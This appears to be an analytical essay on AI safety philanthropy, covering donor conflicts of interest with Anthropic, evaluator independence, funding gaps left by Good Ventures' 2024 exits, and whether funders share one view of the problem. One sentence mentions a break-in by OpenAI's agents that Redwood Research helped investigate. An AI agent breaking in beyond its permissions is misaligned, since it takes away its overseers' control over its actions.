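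Another of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. This is partly right, and it gives donors who want to have the most money when AI is advancing fastest a reason to hold AI shares. But valuations can also fall while the danger remains, which would leave the field with less money and just as much to do. Competition could wipe out the companies' profits without slowing the technology, or, in Chen's example, a government could shut down Anthropic in favor of a rival's chatbot.

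### Can evaluators be independent?

Coefficient has personal as well as financial ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* still listed him among Coefficient's leading people in mid-2026. If he still had a formal role there, it would matter more than the marriage, because an Anthropic employee would have a say at the main funder of groups that assess Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants, but it also found no mechanism that would prevent such influence.

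Other staff have made the same move. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the funder after almost seven years to help design Claude's character. For part of that time, he led the team that examined the funder's basic beliefs about AI risk. Former employees have no vote on grants, but grantmakers who think they might one day work at Anthropic, or whose friends already do, may find it awkward to fund strong criticism of the company.

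Bass makes the harshest version of the charge and calls for a congressional investigation. The main target is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed as an outside evaluator. According to Bass, Good Ventures funds METR with its Anthropic stock, so METR can't damage Anthropic without putting its own funding at risk. Bass adds that the same money supports journalism about AI risk through the Tarbell Center, which increases demand for evaluators. Bass argues that as Anthropic grows, both the journalism and the evaluators get more funding, regardless of the facts.

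Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is wrong or at least disputed, because a donation from someone who owns shares in a company is not a payment from the company. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is also critical of the field's funding, reports that METR deliberately moved away from Coefficient's money. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual network.

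Any single evaluator also has little financial incentive to soften its findings. Suppose a damning report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%. By Bass's figures, Good Ventures would lose $77 million. If it spends 5% of its assets a year, it would have about $4 million less to give annually, and the cut would be spread across malaria, animal welfare, AI safety and everything else it supports. An evaluator that softened its report would protect only its own share of that $4 million, and would risk its reputation by doing so.

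The incentive is stronger for the funder, which bears the whole $77 million loss and decides which evaluators exist. Even if every evaluator is honest, a funder could bias the field by renewing grants to groups whose approach is compatible with Anthropic's business. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, an essay summarized in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, argues that this can happen without anyone intending it. Groups whose conclusions imply constraints on the industry may find it harder to raise money from people the industry made rich.

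The best available evidence is how the funded groups and their donors behave, and some of it counts against the charge. SaferAI, whose main funder is Tallinn, rates twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear safety. It has lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early investor's money buys favorable reviews. But SaferAI also consistently ranks Anthropic first, and an investor may benefit from a low score that still beats every competitor's. Evaluators with no Anthropic-linked donors could check for bias by applying the same criteria to the same companies and seeing whether Anthropic still comes first.

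Harsh judgments of OpenAI are weaker evidence of researchers' independence from their donors. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Stan takes this as a sign that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. But a donor with Anthropic shares might gain from a report that embarrassed OpenAI, because the two companies are rivals.

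Tallinn's own priorities are better evidence of independence. Manifund lists speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among the things Tallinn wants SFF to fund. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting independently supervised inspections between AI laboratories. Critics such as Bass suspect that regulation protects large companies by burdening small ones, and some rules, such as costly licenses, could do that. But a speed limit on the most advanced systems would restrict Anthropic directly and could cost its shareholders a great deal.

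Pressure can come directly from AI companies as well as from donors. METR can test unreleased models only because OpenAI and Anthropic choose to let it, and they could stop even if funding were more diverse.

### Safeguards

Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. On 22 October 2026, it announced that it would by default donate the resulting equity immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures would then profit if such a company did well. The aim, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent. The investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

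Under this arrangement, valuable equity could still let Coefficient give less cash to the Against Malaria Foundation, which it has supported for 15 years, and spend the savings elsewhere. But the charity says it could use $4–5 billion in new funding over six years, so the equity is more likely to add to Coefficient's grants than to replace them.

The bigger limitation is that the policy applies only to equity from Coefficient's future investments, not to the Anthropic shares that Good Ventures already owns, which are the subject of Bass's complaint. Selling those shares and diversifying would address both problems, because Good Ventures' budget would no longer follow Anthropic's share price and its grantees would no longer depend on Anthropic's success. Good Ventures would give up any further rise in the shares, which might have paid for more grants.

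Astralis has a stricter rule and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. It also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy, and says that no single donor dominates its pool. This protects its grantees from the most obvious accusation, that AI companies pay for their work. But a ban on employees' money does not by itself exclude early investors, whose financial stake in a company can be just as large. And if every funder followed Astralis, the field would lose most of the new wealth. The rule makes more sense for evaluators and policy groups, whose usefulness depends on public trust, than for a laboratory whose results others can check.

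Anthropic has promised that its Public Benefit Fund will not use the equity for lobbying or political giving. The fund could still support a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so an evaluator would be less independent with its money than with money from a donor who only holds Anthropic shares. The OpenAI Foundation raises a similar problem because it appoints OpenAI's board, an OpenAI co-founder runs its AI resilience team, and it is hiring someone to make grants for AI model safety.

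Disclosure would be easier than any of these measures, but it is often missing. An Anthropic researcher on SaferAI's advisory board comments on its technical projects, including its method for rating companies, yet SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* contrasts this with medicine, where an institute that evaluated a drug with money from the manufacturer's early investor would have to declare the funding even if its findings were unfavorable to the drug. An AI evaluator could likewise list in each report its main donors' stakes in the companies it rates and any staff from those companies who advised on the method.

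## Finding the research and organizations that go without money

Some AI safety work goes unfunded because the main donor does not want to pay for it, and some because the proposals are weak, hardly anyone applies, or the funder has nobody who can judge the work. A second large funder would help where the donor is refusing, and perhaps where too few people can judge proposals, but not where proposals are weak. A list of unfunded projects is therefore poor evidence that concentrated funding does harm until someone works out why each one lacks money.

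### How to find the cause of a gap

The best evidence that a donor is causing a funding gap is the opinion of the donor's own advisers. If Coefficient Giving's staff want to recommend a project and Good Ventures won't pay for it, people who know the field well thought the work was worth the money. A later grant from another funder is also evidence, but it is strong only if the work then goes well, because the grant alone shows only that someone else liked the idea. When the cause is a shortage of staff, grants in an area stay low for years, then jump soon after the funder hires a specialist.

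| What an observer finds | Likely cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers recommend the work and the donor declines | Donor preference | Another donor |
| Grants jump after the funder hires a specialist | Too few staff | More grantmakers |
| Money is on offer and few people apply | Too few founders or researchers | Training and recruitment |
| Several well-informed funders look and decline | Weak proposals, or a blind spot they share | Better proposals, or a different kind of funder |

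One cause of a funding gap can also produce another. Suppose a donor refuses to fund conservative policy groups for two years. People who might have started one take other jobs, and when the donor relents, few groups apply. An observer would then blame the gap on a lack of applicants. If applications rise over the next year or two, the refusal was probably part of the reason there were so few.

Rejected applicants rarely have enough information to tell whether a funder disliked their field, their plan or their staff. Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, complained that the five largest institutional funders used no formal criteria for most grants in AI governance. He had spent five years refereeing grant competitions for homelessness services, where the organizers gave applicants more information by publishing everyone's score.

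Technical safety research is a fairly clear case of a funding gap caused by staffing. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who had just served as an SFF recommender, wrote in January 2025 that Good Ventures was probably underfunding technical nonprofits, partly because its advisers had struggled to hire. He added that they had recently made hires. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building then more than doubled in 2025. Hiring was not the only cause of the gap, since Coefficient admitted in October 2025 that it had also been slow to respond as the research became more productive. But there is no sign that Good Ventures objected to the work.

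### The exits of 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas, which together received less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of the money in any one program. It also dropped its plans to enter new causes in the near term. The foundation said its leaders didn't have time to engage with all the areas it had taken on. It also said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities behind.

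The announcement did not name the areas, but grantees and other donors pieced together a list that included the welfare of wild animals, insects and shrimp, and the moral status of AI systems. Good Ventures also withdrew from parts of the rationality community, a movement devoted to better reasoning, where much of the early thinking about AI risk took place. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the movement's main forum, LessWrong, lost its Good Ventures funding.

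The exits mattered more to some of the affected fields than "less than 5%" suggests. In a discussion under Muehlhauser's *lukeprog's quick takes*, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, put Good Ventures' grants at about $600 million a year, so 5% would be $30 million. That is a small amount for the foundation but could be most of the money in a small field. The percentage also leaves out grants that were never made. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the moral status of AI systems as a new area, but Good Ventures said no.

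Other donors replaced some of the money. The forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* includes a report from Rethink Priorities, a research group that had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency founder Jed McCaleb, agreed to pay for the group's insect work through 2026. The group's other invertebrate and wild animal projects still had no secure funding.

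On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to grants on the moral status of AI systems. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, and some research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. Berger did not think this was a huge change, because Coefficient was working more with other donors. He did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationality community in the update.

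### Was it about reputation?

In a podcast, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka said that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, and one that was safe but needed explaining would be turned down, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka has also said that Good Ventures was excluding people and organizations by association, so a group linked to an unwelcome idea could lose support for its AI safety work too.

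Habryka's organization lost money in the change, and the podcast's hosts acknowledge that the episode is one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end. Several months earlier, Muehlhauser had disputed the broadest version of Habryka's claim, that Open Philanthropy would fund nothing even slightly right of center. He said that Good Ventures had ruled out only some kinds of right-of-center advocacy, that the boundaries were fuzzy, and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors.

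Moskovitz thought "reputation" was too narrow a word. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as resources more limited than money, in remarks that a listener collected in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He also said he could not know all the grantees and could not "divorce [himself] from responsibility for them, reputationally or otherwise." Habryka replied that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad picture but objected to parts of it.

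A grantee who loses money is equally badly off under either explanation, but the two lead to different predictions. A donor worried about reputation will avoid groups that might embarrass him even if someone else chooses them, while a donor short of attention may fund the same groups if someone else does the choosing.

Moskovitz's recent giving fits the second description better. In 2024 he said the public would hold him responsible for grants made with his money even if an intermediary chose them, but he has since donated to both SFF and Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons appears to be the grant platform that Habryka described to Austin Chen of Manifund in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. If so, Moskovitz is now paying for grants through a system built by one of the people he stopped funding. His worry about reputation may also have eased since 2024.

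At least one of Habryka's predictions was wrong. In 2024 he guessed, while stressing his uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, but Coefficient gave Redwood a grant in 2026. His account of how Good Ventures treated the rationality community is much better supported, because Moskovitz confirmed that he had drawn the lines broadly and no longer wanted to be responsible for that community.

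### How much better could an outside donor do?

Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that the grants it could recommend to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants (the least valuable ones Good Ventures still makes). If Good Ventures were willing and able to make the better grants, it would make them first and the difference would disappear, so something other than a shortage of money must be stopping it.

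The donor's preferences are one possibility, but many grantees also limit how much they take from Good Ventures. Suppose a marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar, and a group that does 2 units accepts one dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere. An outside dollar then does 2 units of good directly. It also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a marginal grant to the group, which adds 1 unit. The total gain is 3 units, although the group is only twice as good as a marginal grant. By the same arithmetic, an advantage of two to five times requires a group only 1.5 to 3 times as good.

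Todd's estimate from January 2025 is similar in size. He thought that organizations in the categories Good Ventures would not fund, or would not fully fund, could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that in the SFF round he had worked on, these organizations had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to get a grant. SFF had planned to give $5–15 million in that round and gave more than $19 million, but funding gaps remained.

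Both estimates are rough guesses, and Coefficient was trying to attract donors. But it was also admitting that its largest client was passing up better grants than some it made, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate that. The advantage has probably shrunk since then, because other funders expect to give several times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

Some of the funding gaps on Todd's list have narrowed. He estimated that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organization. Those in Europe and Asia can now seek funding from the Astralis Foundation. Todd also listed METR, which had a fast-growing computing budget and no recent money from Open Philanthropy, though going without that money was largely METR's own choice.

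### The moral status of AI systems

Research on whether AI systems could be conscious, or have interests that matter morally, is the clearest example of a funding gap caused by Good Ventures. After Good Ventures refused to enter the area, other funders moved in. In May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a joint program from Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic. The announcement's author had long thought the area "seriously overlooked." Good Ventures changed its position four months after the announcement.

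By 2026 the area had several sources of money. Longview ran another call for proposals, which closed in July. It offered research fellowships of up to $150,000 a year and grants that were typically between $50,000 and $2 million. Macroscopic supports the area as one of its main interests, and Good Ventures will consider Coefficient's recommendations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also hired people to work in the area.

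Longview now thinks the main bottleneck is the small number of people in the field. It is paying for doctoral study, career changes and mentorship, which makes sense if researchers are scarcer than money. The earlier refusal may have contributed to the shortage, since few people will train for a field with no visible funding, but the topic was also very new.

The field is still small. Longview thinks there should be at least ten times as much research on which features are associated with sentience and whether AI systems have them. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* also says that researchers have paid much less attention to what could make an AI system's experience good or bad than to whether it has experiences at all. A philosopher with a purely theoretical project would still struggle to get funding from Longview, which prefers work that bears on practical decisions.

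### Right-of-center policy groups

Good Ventures' preferences clearly limited funding for conservative groups working on AI policy, but people disagree about how much this mattered. Muehlhauser said in late 2024 that millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available from other donors for such work. His team had searched for years and found only a few opportunities it thought good enough. Habryka replied that the team did not know most of the people who could do the work, and that Good Ventures' attitude discouraged founders from trying.

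Public grant records do not settle the question. In the forum thread on the funding shift, defenders of Open Philanthropy cited grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, for work on immigration, and a 2021 grant to a criminal justice program at the American Conservative Union. Neither was for AI policy, and the second came well before the change Habryka describes. Another participant used an AI model to check the list of 2024 grants and found no clear example of a right-of-center American group. But that list covered less than a year under the new policy, and an AI model can easily misjudge a group's politics from a one-line description.

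Good Ventures does fund organizations that work with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowship program, which places people in policy jobs, but that is different from funding a conservative organization. A conservative group may be better off with a conservative donor, because policymakers look at who funds it. Coefficient Giving makes this point itself, and the Bull Moose Project's report on Moskovitz's network shows how conservative activists might attack a group for taking his money.

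In 2026 these groups can seek money from Good Ventures case by case, or from the other donors whom Coefficient advises. They probably remain neglected, since Coefficient still cited conservative groups as an example of work outside Good Ventures' scope the day after Berger announced the wider policy. A new donor whom conservatives trust would bring something that Good Ventures can't, but would still need to find founders. A surge of good applications since October 2025 would suggest that Habryka was right about why there had been so few.

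### Public advocacy and pause campaigns

Green-Lowe counted about three researchers for every advocate working on AI governance in the United States, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He thought the field already had a dozen good policy proposals but nobody to draft them as bills or persuade legislators to pass them, and that no research discovery could replace that political work. He also thought grantmakers with research backgrounds were more comfortable funding research.

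Green-Lowe was raising money for an advocacy group, so he had an interest in the conclusion. His ratio also counts people rather than money or influence, and does not by itself show what the right balance would be. Advocates rely on evidence that researchers produce, and ten advocates with weak evidence may achieve less than five with strong evidence.

Muehlhauser, whose team recommends many of the grants in this area, takes a more mixed view. He credits most of the concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. His examples are government AI safety institutes, AI companies' safety policies and export controls on chips. He says public argument is a small part of the work and has limited effect while the evidence of danger is unclear. But he also calls the lack of political will the greatest barrier to action, and wants people who expect superintelligence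 to kill everyone to say so loudly and often. This supports part of Green-Lowe's case, because if political will is the main thing missing, funders need a good reason to spend most of their policy money on something else.

So this gap seems to come more from the advisers' judgment than from the donor overruling them. The law adds to the gap, because American foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Money from individual donors, who can contribute, is therefore unusually useful here.

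Much of the identifiable money for advocacy comes from outside Coefficient. In the round that Todd worked on, SFF gave $1.1 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.6 million to its political arm, neither of which was getting money from Open Philanthropy. Groups calling for a pause have some sympathetic funders, judging by Jaan Tallinn's priorities for SFF and the Future of Life Institute's own campaigning, but far fewer than groups doing policy research. If Green-Lowe is right about what the field needs, groups calling for a pause are still neglected, and a campaign that Tallinn's recommenders reject has few other funders to approach.

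### Foundational theory

Agent foundations is the attempt to define mathematically what it means for a system to have goals, make plans and reason about itself. Its supporters think researchers need this theory to control systems much more capable than people. Todd said Good Ventures was not funding most of this work because its advisers had judged it not good enough, but added that the advisers could be wrong.

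Habryka named more than a dozen people who he thought had shaped the field, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and said that almost none of them could get Open Philanthropy to fund the work they considered most important. Even if he is right, past influence is only moderate evidence that someone's current project is good. A better test would be whether theoretical work that Coefficient declined to fund later proved useful to researchers in other traditions, though this could take many years to find out.

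Habryka also argues that strange, theoretical work attracted Tallinn, McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin to the field. If so, cutting it could cost AI safety more in future donations than it saves. Moskovitz found this hard to believe, and suggested that the same ideas might have put off a much larger group of donors. Interviewing major donors about what first interested them would only partly help settle the question, because any donors who were put off are harder to find.

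In 2026, agent foundations researchers can apply to SFF, and those who know one of Manifund's regrantors can also ask them for funding. Coefficient's grant towards Jacob Tsimerman's institute shows that it will fund mathematicians, but not that it has changed its mind about agent foundations. Agent foundations research probably still depends on a few sympathetic donors. It also has the weakest case for more money of the areas covered here, because the main objection is to its merits and nobody has yet shown that the objection is wrong.

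### Small and new organizations

A large funder can overlook a small group even if its work is good, because weeks of investigation are hard to justify for a $100,000 grant. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was especially likely to miss individuals, urgent requests and new organizations that needed less than $250,000. He suggested that smaller donors could fund groups at the very start, as angel investors do with companies, and refer the best ones to Open Philanthropy when they needed more money.

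Several funders now do roughly this. BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together expect to give $33 million in 2026, compared with about $7 million on record for 2025. That is under 2% of the total for the 13 main funders, but it would pay for more than 130 grants of $250,000. SFF also makes quick grants, and Austin Chen has started an incubator called Surplus for early software projects.

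Founders may now be scarcer than money for their first grant. Coefficient Giving is advertising, through its Project Tailwind, for founders to work on critical problems "that no one owns," which suggests that too few are applying. Someone whose idea isn't on Coefficient's list of initiatives has to look for a first grant elsewhere, but there are more places to look than in 2024.

Raising money gets harder when a new organization has spent its first $250,000 and needs $3 million a year. BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund could support only 11 groups of that size even if they funded nothing else. Most successful new groups will therefore have to get money from Coefficient, SFF or another large funder, and Coefficient has by far the most to give.

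## Judging whether funders share one view of the problem

Most large funders of AI safety agree that preventing catastrophe comes first, but they disagree about how to do it. That agreement is older than the large grants, so the grants can't have created it, but they have probably helped it spread by paying for the courses, fellowships and events through which people enter the field. It is hard to say how much they helped, because none of the main studies of the field compares the people funders supported with those they turned down.

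### Counting views instead of funders

A field with 13 funders could have 13 independent opinions about a project, or only one. A standard statistical formula covers the cases in between. Suppose n equally accurate funders each rate a project, and the correlation between any two funders' errors is ρ. If ρ is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they all make the same errors. The average of their ratings is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ratings:

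n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between funders' errors (ρ) is 0.5, 13 funders are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Doubling the number of funders to 26 adds less than 0.1, but lowering ρ to 0.2 among the original 13 raises the figure to 3.8. So if funders think alike, finding people who make different mistakes helps more than adding funders of the same kind. A funder with unusual views may help even more than the formula implies, because a new project sometimes needs only one funder to say yes.

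SFF could estimate ρ for its own recommenders, since they put a value on applicants before discussing them. For the field as a whole, there is only indirect evidence, such as the fact that some people judge projects for more than one funder. According to Manifund, Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs AISTOF and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program. Two funders that share an adviser may still disagree, but whatever that adviser overlooks can affect both.

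### Where the shared assumptions came from

Many of these grantmakers assume that catastrophic risks matter more than lesser harms, that very powerful AI may be only a few years away, and that money should go where an extra dollar does the most good.

The fear that machines will overpower their makers is much older than today's donors. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The organized field began much later. Campos and Schiff trace its history in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the development of superhuman AI. MIRI turned to the dangers in 2005. It exchanged ideas with Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and both groups thought that aligning superhuman AI with human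 values would be extremely difficult and that AI progress might suddenly accelerate.

Effective altruism, named in 2011, added a way to compare causes by how much good a donation would do. Many effective altruists concluded that extinction was the most important thing to prevent, since it would kill everyone alive and rule out all later generations. On that view, slightly reducing the probability of extinction can do more good than greatly reducing an ordinary harm.

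When Open Philanthropy began its AI risk program in 2016, the community already held most of these beliefs, but the program changed the balance among them. Holden Karnofsky and the researchers Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei expected more gradual progress than MIRI did and thought the technical problems were easier to solve. Campos and Schiff argue that Open Philanthropy's money, $330 million by 2023, let it express its strategic preferences throughout the field. This is the best historical argument that funding changed researchers' views, but experiments on real AI systems were also becoming more informative in those years, and researchers might have moved towards such experiments without the funding.

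Comparing grants by their effects does not always narrow a field. Campos and Schiff explain that effective altruists ask what would have happened without a grant. If ten teams are already pursuing an idea, paying an eleventh may achieve little, so this reasoning favors neglected work. But nobody can observe how much a grant reduced the chance of extinction, so grantmakers have to rely on indirect signs of success, and the signs they look for depend on their view of the problem.

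Jason Green-Lowe recalls a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund suggesting that funders measure projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to make well. If funders used this unit, a project to reduce hiring discrimination would score close to zero however good it was.

### Who works for the funders

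In 2025 Green-Lowe took a census of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. Green-Lowe searched mainly LinkedIn profiles and the funders' websites for people with several years of full-time work in politics or government, including some experience of persuading others to adopt a political position. One person clearly qualified, five were close calls, and ten had minor experience. Green-Lowe counted each close call as half an expert and each person with minor experience as 15% of one, which gives the equivalent of five advocacy experts. A similar calculation gave 19 researchers, or almost four for every advocacy expert.

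Researchers outnumber advocates however the five close calls are classified. The ratio is about two to one if all five count as advocates and almost nine to one if they all count as researchers.

Green-Lowe also looked for people who had made grants at a traditional foundation and found none on the AI teams. According to Green-Lowe, a typical grantmaker did AI safety research for a couple of years, then worked for an effective altruist organization, and then joined a funder. Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but that person was not on Longview's AI team.

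The census has other limits. Green-Lowe did all the classifying alone, and these funders had declined to fund Green-Lowe's advocacy group. The census is more than a year old and leaves out SFF's anonymous recommenders and any outside experts the funders consulted. Most importantly, it counts professions, and two former researchers can disagree completely about AI.

Green-Lowe blames this staffing for the similar surplus of researchers among grantees, but both could have the same cause. If effective altruism mostly attracts people who like research, they will make up most of both the funders' staff and the applicants. A better test would compare grants recommended by former advocates with those recommended by former researchers at the same funder.

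Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that its approach could leave many decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views".

### What studies of the field can show

Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community with common values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four kinds of activity through which the community forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In each, recruiting people and producing ideas reinforce each other. For example, a student who joins a reading group may choose a career on its advice and later write the papers that new members read.

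This explains how a shared view could persist, but the study deliberately covers one community. Without a comparison group, it can't show whether AI safety is more uniform than other young fields, or whether funders made it so. The authors credit the FTX Future Fund's grants with strengthening the community in 2022, but note that the community carried on after the fund collapsed. This suggests it did not depend on that donor, though Open Philanthropy was still paying for much of the field.

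Peer-reviewed research gives a different picture. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases for work on making AI safe, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383. They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify what it sees. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior by AI systems and included the few papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues the older tradition of making aircraft, medicines and software safe, and that existential risk is only part of the field.

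The review shows that a lot of safety research doesn't start from fear of extinction. It is much weaker evidence about philanthropy, because the search ended in November 2023 and left out web forums and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where many grantees publish. The search terms also included any variant of "robust", so papers on noisy data would inevitably be included. Recording the funders named in each paper's acknowledgements would show whether philanthropically funded papers cover a narrower range than the rest.

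Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research, which concerns fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329 at 12 conferences. A paper with only safety keywords counted as safety, one with only ethics keywords counted as ethics, and about 10% were mixed. They then mapped co-authorships and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

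The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the divide. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published in both fields or written mixed papers. The paper also reports that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with their own side. All three percentages are exactly consistent if the 83.1% leaves out every collaboration with a mixed author, and the same is true of the paper's figures for links between publications. If so, the 83.1% describes only people who had never published on the other subject.

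The evidence that a few people connect safety and ethics research is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of it arises because a few researchers have very many co-authors. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is more convincing evidence that the divide is real, though moderate.

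Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide between safety and ethics researchers partly to separate funding streams, which they did not measure. Different training, or dislike of the other side's politics, would produce the same pattern of collaboration. If money is an important cause, researchers who win a grant from a safety funder should afterwards work less with ethics researchers than similar applicants who were narrowly rejected.

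### Who decides what counts as AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simple definition that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. A project to reduce discrimination by hiring software would then qualify as easily as one to prevent human extinction. They argue that AI safety researchers and organizations think and talk in ways that conflict with this definition.

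Nobody has the authority to settle what the problem includes, so each funder decides for itself. Coefficient's Project Tailwind automatically filters out ideas unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The GTR AI Safety Fund includes AI's gradual effects on human development and social behavior. The OpenAI Foundation counts AI's economic effects as part of its resilience agenda but is building a separate program for them. SFF recommended $8 million through its Fairness track in 2026, but Manifund doesn't describe any of the 13 funders it profiles as giving priority to discrimination.

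That absence partly results from how "AI safety funder" is defined, because a foundation that pays only for research on discrimination would not appear on a list of AI safety funders. The definition also affects how concentrated funding looks. If such a foundation had spent $100 million in 2025, counting it would have lowered Coefficient's share from 72% to 61%.

There is a reasonable case for defining safety narrowly, because a donor worried about extinction wants to know how much money goes to preventing it, and a total that includes every harmful use of software would hide that. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who come to the subject by another route, mislead the public about what safety work involves, and turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. The same methods can also help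 with both existential risk and other harms. For example, tools for seeing how a model reaches its answers can help find racial bias as well as deception.

A dominant funder's definition of the problem can shape who enters the field, while a small funder's affects only its own grantees. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million for general support, and in September 2026 it handed BlueDot its program for people changing careers. BlueDot now takes those applicants and funds moves into AI safety or biosecurity. Coefficient also has an open call for programs and events on catastrophic risk and effective altruism. It is therefore funding the spread of the ideas behind its own approach, and some of the people it reaches will later become researchers and grantmakers.

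Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that a tight circle of donors close to effective altruism funds much of the training, including MATS, where applications rose about twentyfold in three years. Many probably applied because they already thought AI was dangerous, and such people would apply whoever funded the program. But a program with far more applicants than places can choose whom to admit, and its choice of mentors determines what participants work on.

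The growth of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network computes its answers, may be an example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study interpretability, joke that students need advisers, funders need grantees, and there is free pizza. But Anthropic's published results could have attracted students on their own. If grantmakers were driving the trend, interest should have risen fastest where they offered money.

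### Critics from two directions

Some AI ethics researchers argue that the focus on existential risk is a distraction. They say speculation about a future catastrophe that may never happen takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI systems are already harming, often members of marginalized groups, and delays justice for them.

The argument is weak as a claim about these donors' money. Coefficient's other causes include malaria and animal welfare, so if it stopped funding AI safety, most of the money would probably go to those rather than to research on algorithmic bias. Publications show little sign of crowding out either, since Roytburg and Miller found slightly more pure ethics papers than pure safety papers. Campos and Schiff note that AI ethics has been unusually successful, for a new area of technology policy, at getting governments' attention. None of this shows how much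 larger the ethics field would have been without competition from AI safety.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that a small group has too much influence over what "safety" means. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson described the field as close to a monoculture in 2023, and Campos and Schiff think the rationality community's influence is partly responsible. A field can look like a monoculture to outsiders even when its members argue constantly. Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser, for example, has written that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He differs from Yudkowsky mainly on how confident anyone can be, which is a small disagreement to someone who works on biased hiring software.

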